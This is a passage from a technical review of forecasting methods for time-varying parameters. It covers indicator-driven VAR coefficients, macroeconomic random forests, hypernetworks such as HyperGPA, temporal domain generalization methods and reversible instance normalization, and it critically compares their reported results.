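Hardy and Korobilis standardise every indicator to an average of zero. If the average covers exactly the data used for fitting, the running total ends at zero, where it began, so the next forecast uses the same coefficients as the start of the sample. If the average also covers later data, the forecast relies on information that nobody had at the time. Including a constant among the indicators would solve the problem, because the coefficients could then also follow a trend. The simulated indicators include a constant, but the lists of indicators for the real data do not.

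### The horseshoe prior

A VAR with three series and two lags has seven coefficients per equation. Letting each coefficient vary with twelve indicators adds 84 interaction terms per equation. If the coefficients followed random walks instead, each equation would have 1,631 coefficient values over the 233 months of the first estimation sample in the monthly test. The 84 interaction terms are far fewer, but still too many to estimate freely.

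Hardy and Korobilis expect most indicators to be irrelevant to most coefficients, so they use a horseshoe prior, which shrinks small effects strongly towards zero and barely shrinks large ones. Each effect has a normal prior centred on zero. The prior's standard deviation is a global scale, shared by the whole equation, multiplied by a local scale for that effect. A small global scale shrinks all the effects. Each local scale has a median of 1 but a 6% chance of exceeding 10, so an effect with strong support in the data can avoid this shrinkage.

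For example, if an estimate from the data has a standard error of 1, a prior standard deviation of 0.1 shrinks it to 1% of its size, while one of 10 keeps 99% of it. For a fair comparison, one of the rival models has the same kind of prior on its random steps.

### Simulated jumps and regimes

Tests of the method used simulated regressions with four inputs and measured how far the estimated coefficients were from the true ones. In the first design, the coefficients drifted slowly, except that all of them jumped for six observations about two thirds of the way through. In the second, they drifted and also changed with a regime and with a measure of stress.

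The indicators were either random numbers or a set that included signals of the timing of the changes but not their size. The table shows squared errors relative to those of the random-walk model, averaged over the four coefficients, for the case with 60 indicators and highly persistent inputs.

| Observations | Jump, random indicators | Jump, informative indicators | Regimes, random indicators | Regimes, informative indicators |
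|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.26 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 0.35 |

Random indicators do fairly well in the first design because the running total of random numbers is a random walk, and a weighted sum of many random walks can approximate a drifting path. But in the second design, with only 20 random indicators and 200 observations, the errors were 2.3 to 3.2 times those of the random-walk model.

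Hardy and Korobilis conclude that the method loses little when coefficients drift in the conventional way. But neither design had smooth drift alone, which they left out because it would trivially favour the random-walk model. The loss from using indicators in that case therefore remains unmeasured. The informative signals were also better than any a real forecaster is likely to have, since in the first design they marked the exact dates of the jump.

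### Forecasts for the United States and the euro area

The main test used monthly US data from 1985 to November 2023. The VAR contained industrial production, consumer price inflation and the federal funds rate, and the twelve indicators included credit spreads, consumer sentiment, and indices of economic and geopolitical uncertainty. A second test used quarterly euro-area data from 1975 to 2024, with indicators such as oil prices, unemployment and world output. In both tests, the researchers refitted every model at each forecast origin on an expanding window that initially covered half the sample.

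The table shows MSFEs relative to a constant VAR fitted by least squares. The last column is for a constant VAR with a single summary of the indicators as an extra variable.

| Series and horizon | Coefficients follow indicators | Random walk, Primiceri's prior | Random walk, horseshoe | Constant coefficients, changing volatility | Indicators as a variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US production, 1 month | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
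| US production, 3 months | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| US production, 6 months | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| US production, 12 months | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| US production, 24 months | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| US inflation, 1 month | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| US inflation, 3 months | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| US inflation, 6 months | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
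| US inflation, 12 months | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| US inflation, 24 months | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Euro-area GDP, 1 quarter | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| Euro-area GDP, 4 quarters | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 1.13 |
| Euro-area GDP, 8 quarters | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.25 |
| Euro-area inflation, 1 quarter | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Euro-area inflation, 4 quarters | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.20 | 0.81 | 1.10 |
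| Euro-area inflation, 8 quarters | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.28 |

The strongest result is for American inflation, where the method had the lowest error at every horizon tested from two to 18 months. For industrial production it was best from three to nine months, but only 1% to 2% better than constant coefficients with changing volatility. It cut the error for euro-area GDP one quarter ahead by 61% compared with the constant VAR, but changing volatility alone cut it by 46%. It was the worst model tested for euro-area inflation one quarter ahead.

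The US forecasts one month ahead were best when the indicators entered the model as an ordinary variable. That model did worse at most other horizons. Hardy and Korobilis infer that their gains come from adapting the coefficients, not just from extra information. This inference is only partly convincing because the rival model used only one summary of twelve indicators.

The method was also weak at forecasting bad outcomes. For American industrial production, its forecasts of the 10% quantile scored 2% to 15% worse than those of the constant VAR at every horizon, though other models with changing volatility had the same problem.

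In a third test, on quarterly US data from 1963 to 2025, the method was again among the best for GDP but not for inflation. Its relative error for inflation two years ahead was 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the random walk with the horseshoe prior. The researchers suggest that the indicators, mostly standard financial and economic series, were less forward-looking than the uncertainty indices in the monthly test. The longer record also includes the large, slow rise and fall of inflation in the 1970s and 1980s, which suits a random walk.

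### Indicators must move when the coefficients do

The method assumes that the chosen indicators move when the coefficients do, and that the link between them stays the same. Suppose a rival opens next to the coffee shop and cuts its everyday prices without running any promotions. The true effect of a discount falls from 3 to 1, but the indicator doesn't move, so the model still forecasts a 30% rise in sales from a 10% discount. A Kalman filter would gradually correct the coefficient from the forecast errors, but with the indicator model the forecaster has to re-estimate it, and even then can attribute the change only to indicators that happened to move.

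The opposite mistake is also possible. A burst of promotions that has no effect on the shop's customers would still lower the coefficient, which would stay low after the promotions ended.

Choosing the indicators in hindsight makes the assumption look safer than it is. Hardy and Korobilis select variables that captured important breaks in the past, and their American test period includes both the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. Several of the uncertainty indices first appeared in 2015 or later, so a forecaster in 2008 could not have used them. The model also does not forecast the indicators, so it uses next period's coefficients at every horizon. A two-year forecast therefore assumes the coefficients will not change after the next period.

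### Letting trees choose the indicators

Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, leaves the choice of indicators to an algorithm. The model is again a small linear regression, but its coefficients are a flexible function of a large set of observed variables $S_t$:

$$y_t = X_t\beta_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \beta_t = \mathcal{F}(S_t)$$

The function $\mathcal{F}$ is a random forest, which is an average of many decision trees, though a neural network could be used instead. To grow a tree, the algorithm tries splitting the data at different values of various indicators. It fits one regression on each side of a split and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error plus a penalty for large coefficients.

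Suppose four 10% discounts raised coffee sales by 31%, 29%, 11% and 9%, and rivals ran many promotions during the last two. A single coefficient of 2 gives a total squared error of 404. Splitting the data by rival promotions gives coefficients of 3 and 1 and reduces the error to 4. The algorithm then looks for further splits within each part.

A single deep tree would fit noise. The forest grows each tree on a random selection of the data and, by default, considers a random third of the indicators at each split. According to *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (2021), averaging these varied trees provides most of the method's protection against overfitting.

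The forest can also represent a structural break by splitting on the date, though Goulet Coulombe regards this as a last resort. If inflation responds less to unemployment because the economy has become more open, interacting unemployment with trade takes far less data than estimating the coefficient's whole path. Unlike the running totals of Hardy and Korobilis, splits on an indicator's level also let a coefficient return to its old value as soon as the indicator does, which suits recurring regimes.

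Goulet Coulombe tested the forest on quarterly American data, using 248 series to make forecasts from 2003 to 2014. For the change in unemployment, the best version's root mean squared error was 25% to 30% lower than that of a simple autoregression. About half of the gain came from summarising each indicator's recent history, which also helps an ordinary random forest. The rest came from the linear part and other changes to the algorithm. One quarter ahead, the model predicted the steep rise in unemployment in 2008, because the coefficient on forward-looking variables such as credit spreads and building permits nearly doubles around recessions. However, the test period contains only that one recession.

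Goulet Coulombe used cross-validation to choose how much the random-walk coefficients in the same unemployment equation could drift, and the resulting coefficients were almost flat. This supports Hardy and Korobilis's diagnosis. However, Hardy and Korobilis doubt that forests suit VARs, where so much flexibility can make the forecasts unstable. Neither study compares the two methods directly.

For inflation, an ordinary random forest with the same indicators was slightly more accurate than the forest with a linear part, because recent inflation had little predictive value in the test period and the linear part added little. But simulations suggest that letting coefficients vary loses little accuracy even when the true coefficients are constant. In that case, the forest's root mean squared error was typically less than 10% above that of forecasts made with the true coefficients.

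Even a wide choice of indicators cannot help if the link between indicators and coefficients changes. Goulet Coulombe fitted a forest to data up to 1995 and used later indicators to project how strongly inflation would respond to unemployment. The projected response weakened after the 2008 recession, as it had after every recession since 1960. But before the downturns of the 2000s, the projected response was as strong as in the 1970s, and much stronger than in a forest fitted to data up to 2019. The indicators still tracked the coefficient's ups and downs, but its overall level had fallen, and only refitting the forest on newer data could reveal that.

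## Hypernetworks that generate the next period's parameters

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the parameters of another network, called the target model. Without a hidden layer, it would link indicators to coefficients linearly, as Hardy and Korobilis do, but adding one means it can also learn thresholds and combinations of indicators.

Suppose the coffee shop forecasts its weekly sales, in cups, as an intercept plus a slope times the discount in percent. A tiny hypernetwork takes the number of promotions rivals are running, $z$, and computes one hidden value, $h = \max(0, z-1)$. It then outputs an intercept of $100 - 5h$ and a slope of $3 - h$.

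| Rival promotions z | Hidden value h | Intercept | Slope | Forecast with a 10% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 130 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 130 |
| 2 | 1 | 95 | 2 | 115 |
| 3 | 2 | 90 | 1 | 100 |

The forecaster trains only the hypernetwork. If the forecast is 115 cups and the shop sells 105, the error is 10 cups. This error depends on the slope and intercept, which depend on the hypernetwork's weights, so the chain rule gives a gradient for every weight. Training therefore doesn't require knowing the right slope for any week. After training, the hypernetwork's weights stay fixed, and only the slope and intercept change as new values of $z$ arrive.

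In this example, the parameters suit the conditions of the current week. A hypernetwork can also generate parameters for a whole future period, which is harder because it has to predict how the series will behave.

### Parameters for the current input

Duan, He and colleagues (2022), in *Combating Distribution Shift for Accurate Time Series Forecasting via Hypernetworks*, generate parameters for the current input. Their method, HTSF, has "hyper layers" that read past data and "main layers" that make the forecast. For air quality in Beijing, it works as follows:

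1. The hyper layers average a 28-day stretch of hourly readings into 28 daily values, and a recurrent network turns each day into a vector.
2. At each step, an attention mechanism scores these vectors by their relevance to the main layer's current state and averages them, with more weight on those with higher scores.
3. A linear layer turns this average into the main layer's weights for that step.

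Duan and colleagues assume that $P(X)$ changes over time but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not, so they designed the method for changes in the inputs, not for concept drift. The trained hypernetwork is a fixed function of past data, so one could regard the whole system as a single fixed model whose inputs include a long history.

The method's root mean squared error was about 4% lower than AdaRNN's on the air quality data and 2.6% lower on household electricity use. AdaRNN trains a recurrent network to represent dissimilar periods of the past in similar ways. Adding the method to AGCRN, a network for road traffic, lowered the error by 7% and 3% on the two data sets where the researchers report results with and without it. The traffic forecasts used readings from the last hour, but the hyper layers also used week-long stretches of history, so some of the gain may come from the extra history rather than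 from changing the weights.

### How HyperGPA forecasts parameters

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Time Series Forecasting with Hypernetworks Generating Parameters in Advance*, argue that retraining comes too late, because a model needs time to collect enough data after each change. Their method, HyperGPA, generates parameters for the next period before it begins. It needs a group of related series, such as weekly flu cases in 51 American states. For the flu data, where each period is a year, it has five steps:

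1. HyperGPA reads the last two years of data for every state. A neural controlled differential equation, which is a continuous-time version of a recurrent network, turns them into one hidden vector per state.
2. A graph inside this network, which HyperGPA learns from the data, determines how much each state's vector depends on those of other states.
3. From the final vector, HyperGPA computes a query for each block of the target model's parameters, such as a weight matrix. A second graph network passes information between blocks that are connected in the target model.
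4. An attention mechanism compares each query with a small set of candidate versions of that block and mixes them.
5. The target model uses the mixed parameters to forecast throughout the following year. Its mean squared error is the loss that trains the hypernetwork and the candidates together.

The equation for the hidden vector of state $i$ is

$$h_i(T) = h_i(1) + \int_1^T G\big(h_1(t), \ldots, h_M(t)\big)\,dX_i(t)$$

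$X_i$ is a line through the state's observations, and $M$ is the number of states. The network $G$ determines how strongly the hidden vector responds when that line rises or falls. Because $G$ depends on all $M$ hidden vectors, an early flu wave in one state can affect the parameters for another.

For parameter block $l$, the mixing step is

$$\hat{\theta}_i^{\,l} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} a_{c,i}^{\,l}\,\tilde{\theta}_c^{\,l}$$

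The $C$ candidates $\tilde{\theta}_c$ are the same for every state, but the attention weights $a$ differ. If the candidates for the coffee shop's slope are 3 and 1, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the slope is 1.5. Because the weights are positive and add up to one, the parameters HyperGPA generates for a new period always lie between its candidates, so the slope could never be 0.5.

Mixing candidates also keeps the hypernetwork small, because it outputs only a few attention weights for each block instead of every parameter. For many of their final models, Lee and colleagues added a loss term that trains the target model with only the highest-weighted candidate for each block, so that the candidates are useful forecasters on their own.

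### Results on flu, share prices and climate

Lee and colleagues used four data sets: the weekly flu data from 2011 to 2020, daily share prices of 30 American companies and of 30 Chinese companies over 20 months, and monthly American climate data from 1981 to 2012. A period was two months for the share prices and a year for the other data. They tested on the last period and chose the settings using the one before it.

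The six target models were two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), a version of each that takes in one sequence and outputs another, and two continuous-time networks. Each used the last ten observations to forecast the next two, or the next four for share prices. The researchers trained every combination five times and averaged the errors. The table shows the mean squared errors with the LSTM as the target model.

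| Method | Flu | US shares | Chinese shares | US climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.367 | 0.213 | 0.050 | 0.239 |
| HyperLSTM | 0.582 | 0.751 | 0.103 | 0.249 |
| AdaRNN | 0.740 | 0.379 | 0.321 | 0.595 |
| RevIN | 0.506 | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.589 |
| HyperGPA | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.221 |

HyperLSTM is an earlier hypernetwork that changes the parameters at every step. RevIN rescales each input by its own recent mean and spread, then reverses the rescaling in the forecast.

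HyperGPA cut the LSTM's error by 68% on the flu data but by only 8% on the climate data. Lee and colleagues report average reductions of 44% to 64%, depending on the target model. These averages match their detailed results only if the climate data are left out, and over all four data sets the average reductions are 34% to 50%. The averages for the rival methods do include the climate data, which makes RevIN look worse. Its reported average for the LSTM is 28% worse than ordinary training, but on the flu and share data alone it was about 12% better.

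On US shares, HyperGPA's error was 77% below that of ordinary training but only 21% below RevIN's. Much of its advantage probably came from following the price level, which RevIN does without changing any parameters. The study does not compare HyperGPA with a naïve forecast, which is hard to beat for share prices.

A competing method's accuracy can depend heavily on the test. AdaRNN was less accurate than an ordinary LSTM on all four data sets here, but in the air quality tests of Duan and colleagues its error was 29% to 68% lower than an ordinary LSTM's.

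In Lee and colleagues' tests, removing either of HyperGPA's graphs raised the error in almost all cases. Generating the parameters directly, without candidates, led to overfitting on the flu data. Using more than three past periods as input made the forecasts worse. HyperGPA's errors changed little as the target model's hidden layer varied from 8 to 256 units, while ordinary training was unreliable with small layers. A forecaster can therefore use a small target model, but has to keep the larger hypernetwork to generate its parameters.

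### What the comparison leaves open

HyperGPA learned from all the series together, while the models it was compared with were each trained on a single series. The flu data contain about 20,000 training examples, or roughly 400 per state, so HyperGPA had about 50 times as many examples as each of those models. The comparison should also have included a global model fitted to all states without a hypernetwork. Removing the graphs from HyperGPA is not a substitute, because the reduced versions still learn from every state.

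HyperGPA also had newer data than the competing models, since it generated parameters for the test year from the two years before it. Lee and colleagues used the year before the test to choose the competing models' settings, and they don't mention refitting those models with that year included. If they did not refit them, the competing models' training data ended a year before the test began. In the weekly sales example, holding back 52 weeks of data adds 0.52 to the MSFE.

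The five runs show how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how much it depends on the test period, because all five use the same test year. The flu data end in 2020, so that year may include the start of the pandemic, which would make the result weak evidence about ordinary years.

Finally, Lee and colleagues did not retrain any competing model during the test period, although they designed their method to avoid the delay of retraining. To see why this matters, suppose the target model in the sales example is a single mean. One forecaster recomputes it every week from the last 17 weeks, while another uses the best single value anyone could choose in advance for the whole year.

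| How the mean moves | Recomputed weekly | One value for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps, q = 0.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Steady rise of 0.05 a week | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Alternates between 0 and 1 each year | 1.18 | 1.00 |

Weekly retraining is better in the first two cases, even though the steady rise is perfectly predictable, because a single value for the year can't follow changes within it. Forecasting the parameter is better when it jumps at the start of each period in a pattern that the forecaster has learned. HyperGPA's target models also take recent observations as input, so they would follow changes within the year better than a single mean. Retrained networks would too, and the study doesn't show which would be more accurate.

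### Extrapolating a path of parameters

HyperGPA generates parameters from recent data. Another line of work treats the parameters as a time series and extrapolates it. Researchers call this task temporal domain generalization, which means using data from a sequence of periods to produce a model for a later period without any data from that later period. Most tests of these methods use classification tasks.

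*Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (Bai, Ling and Zhao, 2022) introduces DRAIN, which uses a recurrent network to generate a full set of parameters for the target model in each period. Training adjusts the network until each set works well on its period's data. The network takes each set as input for the next period, together with its memory of earlier ones. To keep older knowledge, DRAIN also adds a fraction of the parameters from several earlier periods to each new set. After the last training period, the network runs one more step to produce parameters for the next period.

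The baselines here are closer to normal retraining than the ones HyperGPA was compared with. One trains on all past periods together, which amounts to an expanding window. Another trains only on the last period, like a short rolling window, and a third continues training on each period in turn. The table shows error rates in percent, except for house prices and appliance energy use, where it shows mean absolute errors.

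| Data | All periods | Last period | Each in turn | DRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating moons | 22.4 | 14.9 | 16.7 | 3.2 |
| Rotated digits | 18.6 | 17.2 | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| News popularity | 33.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| Shuttle | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Electricity demand | 23.0 | 25.8 | 27.3 | 12.7 |
| House prices | 11.0 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| Appliance energy | 10.2 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 6.4 |

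DRAIN's gains were large on the first two data sets, where the researchers created perfectly regular drift by rotating crescent-shaped clouds of points or images of digits a little further each period. For house prices, its error was only 4% below that of a model trained on each period in turn. For the popularity of online news, where Bai and colleagues found no strong drift, DRAIN was the least accurate of all the methods.

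DRAIN assumes evenly spaced periods. Koodos, from Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization*, works for data from irregular dates. It fits a set of parameters to each date and compresses each set into a short vector $z$. The method chooses the compression so that the vectors follow a simple linear rule:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = Kz$$

Koodos applies this rule up to any future date and expands the result back into a full set of parameters. The eigenvalues of the matrix $K$ determine how $z$ behaves in the long run. If $z$ is a single number, it more than doubles in ten periods and grows about sevenfold in twenty when $K = 0.1$, and shrinks towards zero when $K = -0.1$. If $z$ is a vector, purely imaginary eigenvalues make it cycle.

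On the rotating moons, Koodos had an error rate of 2.8%, against 13.5% for training on all past data. The gains were smaller on real data. For tropical cyclone strength, Koodos had a mean absolute error of 16.4, compared with 18.7.

The linear rule fitted the rotation well at first, but some of its eigenvalues had a positive real part, so the parameters left the expected path when Cai, Bai and colleagues forecast much further ahead. Restricting $K$ to cycles kept the model accurate for 85 seconds of simulated time. They could do this because they knew the points were rotating, but forecasters seldom know this much about real drift.

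### Later tests of the same methods

Other researchers who reran these methods often got much worse results. Cai, Bai and colleagues found that on four of six data sets, DRAIN did worse than training on all past data. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) reran DRAIN and Koodos in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*. The table compares the percentage error rates on rotated digits.

| Method | DRAIN study | Koodos study | 2026 study |
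|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all past data | 18.6 | 6.6 | 20.0 |
| DRAIN | 7.5 | 59.1 | 61.8 |
| Koodos | – | 4.6 | 61.3 |
| LoTiC | – | – | 8.6 |

Each study found that its own new method performed best and that the earlier ones did badly. This is partly because the later tests were harder. The DRAIN study forecast one period ahead, whereas the later studies tested several future periods, and Cai, Bai and colleagues observed that DRAIN's model seemed to stop changing after the first few. The 2026 study also adapted the methods to large pretrained networks, which they weren't designed for. Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than the others.

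*Prompting-based Temporal Domain Generalization* (2023) reports a better result for DRAIN. DRAIN's largest version had an error 16% to 18% lower than a plain transformer's in the first unseen period and 6% to 10% lower in the next two. It had 254 million parameters, compared with the transformer's 69,000, and took about 12 times as long to train.

The 2026 method, LoTiC, avoids this cost. It starts from LoRA, a common way to adapt a large network by adding a small correction to its weights, and writes the correction for period $t$ as

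$$\Delta W_t = B F_t A$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ stay the same in every period, and only the small square matrix $F_t$ changes. In the smallest network, this adds 1,152 trainable parameters to a correction that has about 225,000. DRAIN needed 514 times as many trainable parameters as the correction itself, Koodos needed 2,069 times as many, and both ran out of memory on larger networks.

In the best version of LoTiC, $F_t$ follows a smooth linear rule, which suits a rotation. On the rotating moons, LoTiC's error with the smallest network was 0.6%, compared with 12.7% for training on the last period alone. The gains were modest on real text, where LoTiC's error in sorting news headlines and research papers by subject was 0.3 to 4.8 percentage points lower than with training on all past data. With the largest network, training on each period in turn did slightly better than LoTiC on the papers.

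This study also leaves out retraining after the test begins. In one task, the models learned from American school portraits taken from 1930 to 1969 and then classified portraits from 1970 to 2013. LoTiC was wrong 9.3% of the time, compared with 11.7% for training on each period in turn. This is good evidence that LoTiC extrapolates better when no new data is available. A model retrained every few years would also have learned from newer portraits.

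### When drift has no pattern

Extrapolation can do harm when a parameter moves at random. Suppose a parameter takes an independent step with variance $s$ each period, and the estimate from each period's data has an error variance of $v$. A forecaster who reuses the latest estimate has an expected squared error of $s + v$ in the next period's parameter. One who adds the latest change again uses $2\hat{\theta}_t - \hat{\theta}_{t-1}$, and the error becomes

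$$2s + 5v$$

The step variance counts twice because the last step is independent of the next one. The estimation error variance counts five times because doubling the latest estimate quadruples its error variance, and the older estimate adds one more.

If the parameter instead changes by the same amount $d$ every period, reusing the latest estimate gives an error of $d^2 + v$, and extrapolation gives $5v$. Extrapolation is better only if $d$ is more than twice the standard error of an estimate. In the sales example, a yearly average has a standard error of 0.14 noise standard deviations. If the mean changed only between years, it would have to move by more than 0.28 noise standard deviations a year, always in the same direction, for extrapolation to be better.

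A trained network can do better than this simple rule by using more than two periods and learning how much weight to give recent changes. But for flu, HyperGPA had only about six past transitions to learn from, and related states probably went through similar transitions at the same time.

*Learning Robust Spectral Dynamics for Temporal Domain Generalization* (2025) introduces FreKoo, a method that tries to separate real parameter movement from noise. It splits each parameter's path into slow and fast components, extrapolates the slow ones and restrains the fast ones. Its successor, *FreKoo++* (2026), extends this to irregularly spaced dates and penalises paths that grow without limit. The approach suits trends and long cycles, but a sudden break also contains fast components, so the filter may treat the start of a lasting change as noise.

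Cai, Bai and colleagues assume in Koodos that the relation between inputs and outcome changes smoothly, which rules out such breaks. HyperGPA does not require smooth change, but it can anticipate a break only if earlier data contain some sign of it. Past French load data contained no sign of the lockdown. A hypernetwork that set parameters once a year would also have kept the wrong ones after the lockdown data arrived.

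### Hypernetworks that change less

Many recent hypernetworks for forecasting generate fewer parameters or respond to current conditions instead of predicting future ones. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) notes that researchers think generating all the weights takes too much computation and data when tabular data shifts over time. It adjusts the features inside the model instead. Proceed, the online method described earlier, also avoids generating all the weights and generates only multipliers.

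In *HN-MVTS*, Savchenko and Kachan (2025) use a hypernetwork to generate only the last layer of a forecasting network, with different weights for each series. The hypernetwork receives a learned vector for each series, so similar series get similar weights. After training, Savchenko and Kachan copy the weights into the forecasting network and discard the hypernetwork, so forecasts take no longer to compute. But the weights don't depend on recent data, so they cannot respond to drift.

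Savchenko and Kachan's results show how a hypernetwork can share information between series, which was also one of HyperGPA's advantages. Adding the hypernetwork to the transformer model PatchTST lowered the error in all 16 tests on road traffic, where hundreds of sensors record related flows, but in only 4 of 16 tests on the electricity, transformer temperature and weather data. The simple linear model DLinear gained more on the weather data, where its error fell by 18% at a horizon of 96 steps.

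*Context-dependent time-series prediction via HyperReservoirs* (Tsuchiyama, Mihana and colleagues, September 2026) returned to parameters that follow the current input. It uses reservoir computing, in which a recurrent network stays fixed and only its output weights are trained. A second, smaller network takes the context as input and adjusts those output weights. This method had the lowest average error in all three tests, which used simulated chaotic systems whose settings or sampling speeds varied.

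Such systems are easier to forecast than most business data because a short stretch of observations can reveal which setting applies. But settings absent from the training data are still a problem. *Beyond Static Models* (2025), which uses hypernetworks to forecast similar systems, explains that forecasting under a new setting is much harder than continuing a known one, because a different setting can change the system's whole behaviour.

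## Fixed parameters with inputs that carry the change

A forecaster can also keep every parameter fixed and transform the data so that the model's input is much the same before and after a change. The oldest such method is differencing, which replaces each observation with its change from the previous one. The model forecasts the next change, and the forecaster adds it to the latest observation. If a series jumps from 100 to 150 and stays there, the differenced series contains one unusual value, 50, and then returns to its earlier pattern.

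Differencing recovers quickly because the forecast starts from the latest observation, but the forecast then includes all of that observation's noise. A model that always forecasts no change gives the naïve forecast. A model can do better by forecasting that each change will partly reverse, and for a drifting mean the best model of this kind is exponential smoothing.

### Reversible instance normalization

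Many neural forecasting models use reversible instance normalization (RevIN), which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2022 and which served as a rival method in the HyperGPA tests. It subtracts the mean of the current input window, divides by the window's standard deviation, makes the forecast and then undoes both steps. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, write it as

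$$\tilde{x} = \alpha\,\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}+\beta, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma_x\,\frac{f_\theta(\tilde{x})-\beta}{\alpha}+\mu_x$$

The mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ are recomputed for each window, while the parameters of the network $f_\theta$ stay fixed. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned in training, but the examples below use $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

Suppose daily sales repeat the pattern 98, 100, 102, and the network has learned that 98 follows 102. Then the whole pattern jumps by 50, so its average rises from 100 to 150.

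| Input window | Mean | Standard deviation | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98, 100, 102 | 100 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 100, 102, 148 | 116.7 | 27.2 | −0.61, −0.54, 1.15 |
| 102, 148, 150 | 133.3 | 27.2 | −1.15, 0.54, 0.61 |
| 148, 150, 152 | 150 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 |

In the first and last rows, the network receives the same input and gives the same output, −1. Undoing the normalization turns this into 98 before the jump and 148 after it, both correct. In between, the network receives shapes that may never have appeared in training. With an hourly series and a window of 504 hours, this transition lasts three weeks.

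For slow drift, a fixed network with RevIN can be as good as a filter. If the network is linear with weights $w_i$, its forecast is $\mu_x + \sum_i w_i(x_i-\mu_x)$. This is a weighted average of the window's observations, and the weights on the observations add up to one whatever the values of $w_i$. With a long enough window, training could find the Kalman filter's weights and reach an MSFE very close to 1.105 in the sales example. Like the filter's gain, those weights would suit only one drift ratio.

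### When the relation changes

Suppose the network forecasts electricity load from the day's temperature. Half the days are at 10 degrees and half at 20. Customers heat with electricity, so load is 110 on cold days and 90 on warm ones. Later they switch to gas heating and install air conditioning, and load becomes 90 on cold days and 110 on warm ones. Both series keep the same mean and standard deviation, so normalization does not correct the forecasts. The network still forecasts 90 for a warm day, which is 20 too low, and this error persists while its parameters stay fixed.

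Normalization can correct for a change in the strength of an input's effect if that input causes all the variation. If the coffee shop alternates between no discount and 10%, and the effect falls from 3 cups per percentage point to 1, sales alternate between 100 and 110 instead of 100 and 130. After normalization the two patterns are identical, so the fixed network correctly forecasts 110 on discount days. With noise in sales, the standard deviation would shrink by a smaller proportion than the effect, and those forecasts would be too high.

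Removing the level also discards information. Berthelier and colleagues give the example of a signal that cannot rise above a limit. If a car park with 200 spaces holds 100, 120 and then 140 cars, 160 is a sensible forecast. If it holds 160, 180 and then 200, the next value cannot be 220. Both windows become −1, 0, 1, so the network receives the same input for both.

### When normalization harms

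Berthelier and colleagues compared RevIN with standard normalization, which uses one mean and one standard deviation from the training data. They used PatchTST on hourly data and tested it on later dates and on customers or sensors that were not in the training data. The table shows mean squared errors. For the last column, they measured the training errors before undoing the normalization, so that small and large series had equal weight.

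| Data | Hours of input, hours forecast | Standard normalization | RevIN | RevIN, trained on normalized errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 168, 24 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Electricity | 504, 504 | 23.04 | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| Solar power | 168, 24 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Solar power | 504, 504 | 3.59 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| Road traffic | 168, 24 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |
| Road traffic | 504, 504 | 6.99 | 8.28 | 8.25 |

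RevIN raised the error on road traffic by 12% to 18%. The traffic series differed little from each other or over time, so there was little shift to remove, and normalization made the training and test data less alike. The large gain on electricity came partly from differences in size between customers rather than from drift. For customers in the training data, RevIN reduced the 24-hour error by 59% instead of 96%. The learned constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ made almost no difference anywhere.

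Windows with unusual values also cause problems. If a shop is closed for the whole window, the standard deviation is zero and the normalized values become extremely large. Berthelier and colleagues removed such windows from their data. If one of 20 values near 100 is wrongly recorded as 1,000, the mean rises to 145 and the standard deviation to about 200. *Noise or Signal?* (2025) reports that RevIN's squared error rose by 683% on data with extreme outliers, and that robust statistics such as the median prevented this.

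### Forecasting the next mean and spread

RevIN adds back the mean of the past window, which is too low if the series is rising. If four weekly averages are 100, 105, 110 and 115, the window's mean is 107.5 and the network has to predict the rest of the rise. SAN, a 2023 method, divides the window into slices, normalizes each one separately and trains a small model to predict the mean and spread of future slices. That model could learn to continue the sequence with 120. Dish-TS, from the same year, uses one small network to set the scaling of the inputs and another for the forecast. Non-stationary Transformers feed the removed mean and spread back into the network's attention layers, so the network can still distinguish a full car park from a half-empty one.

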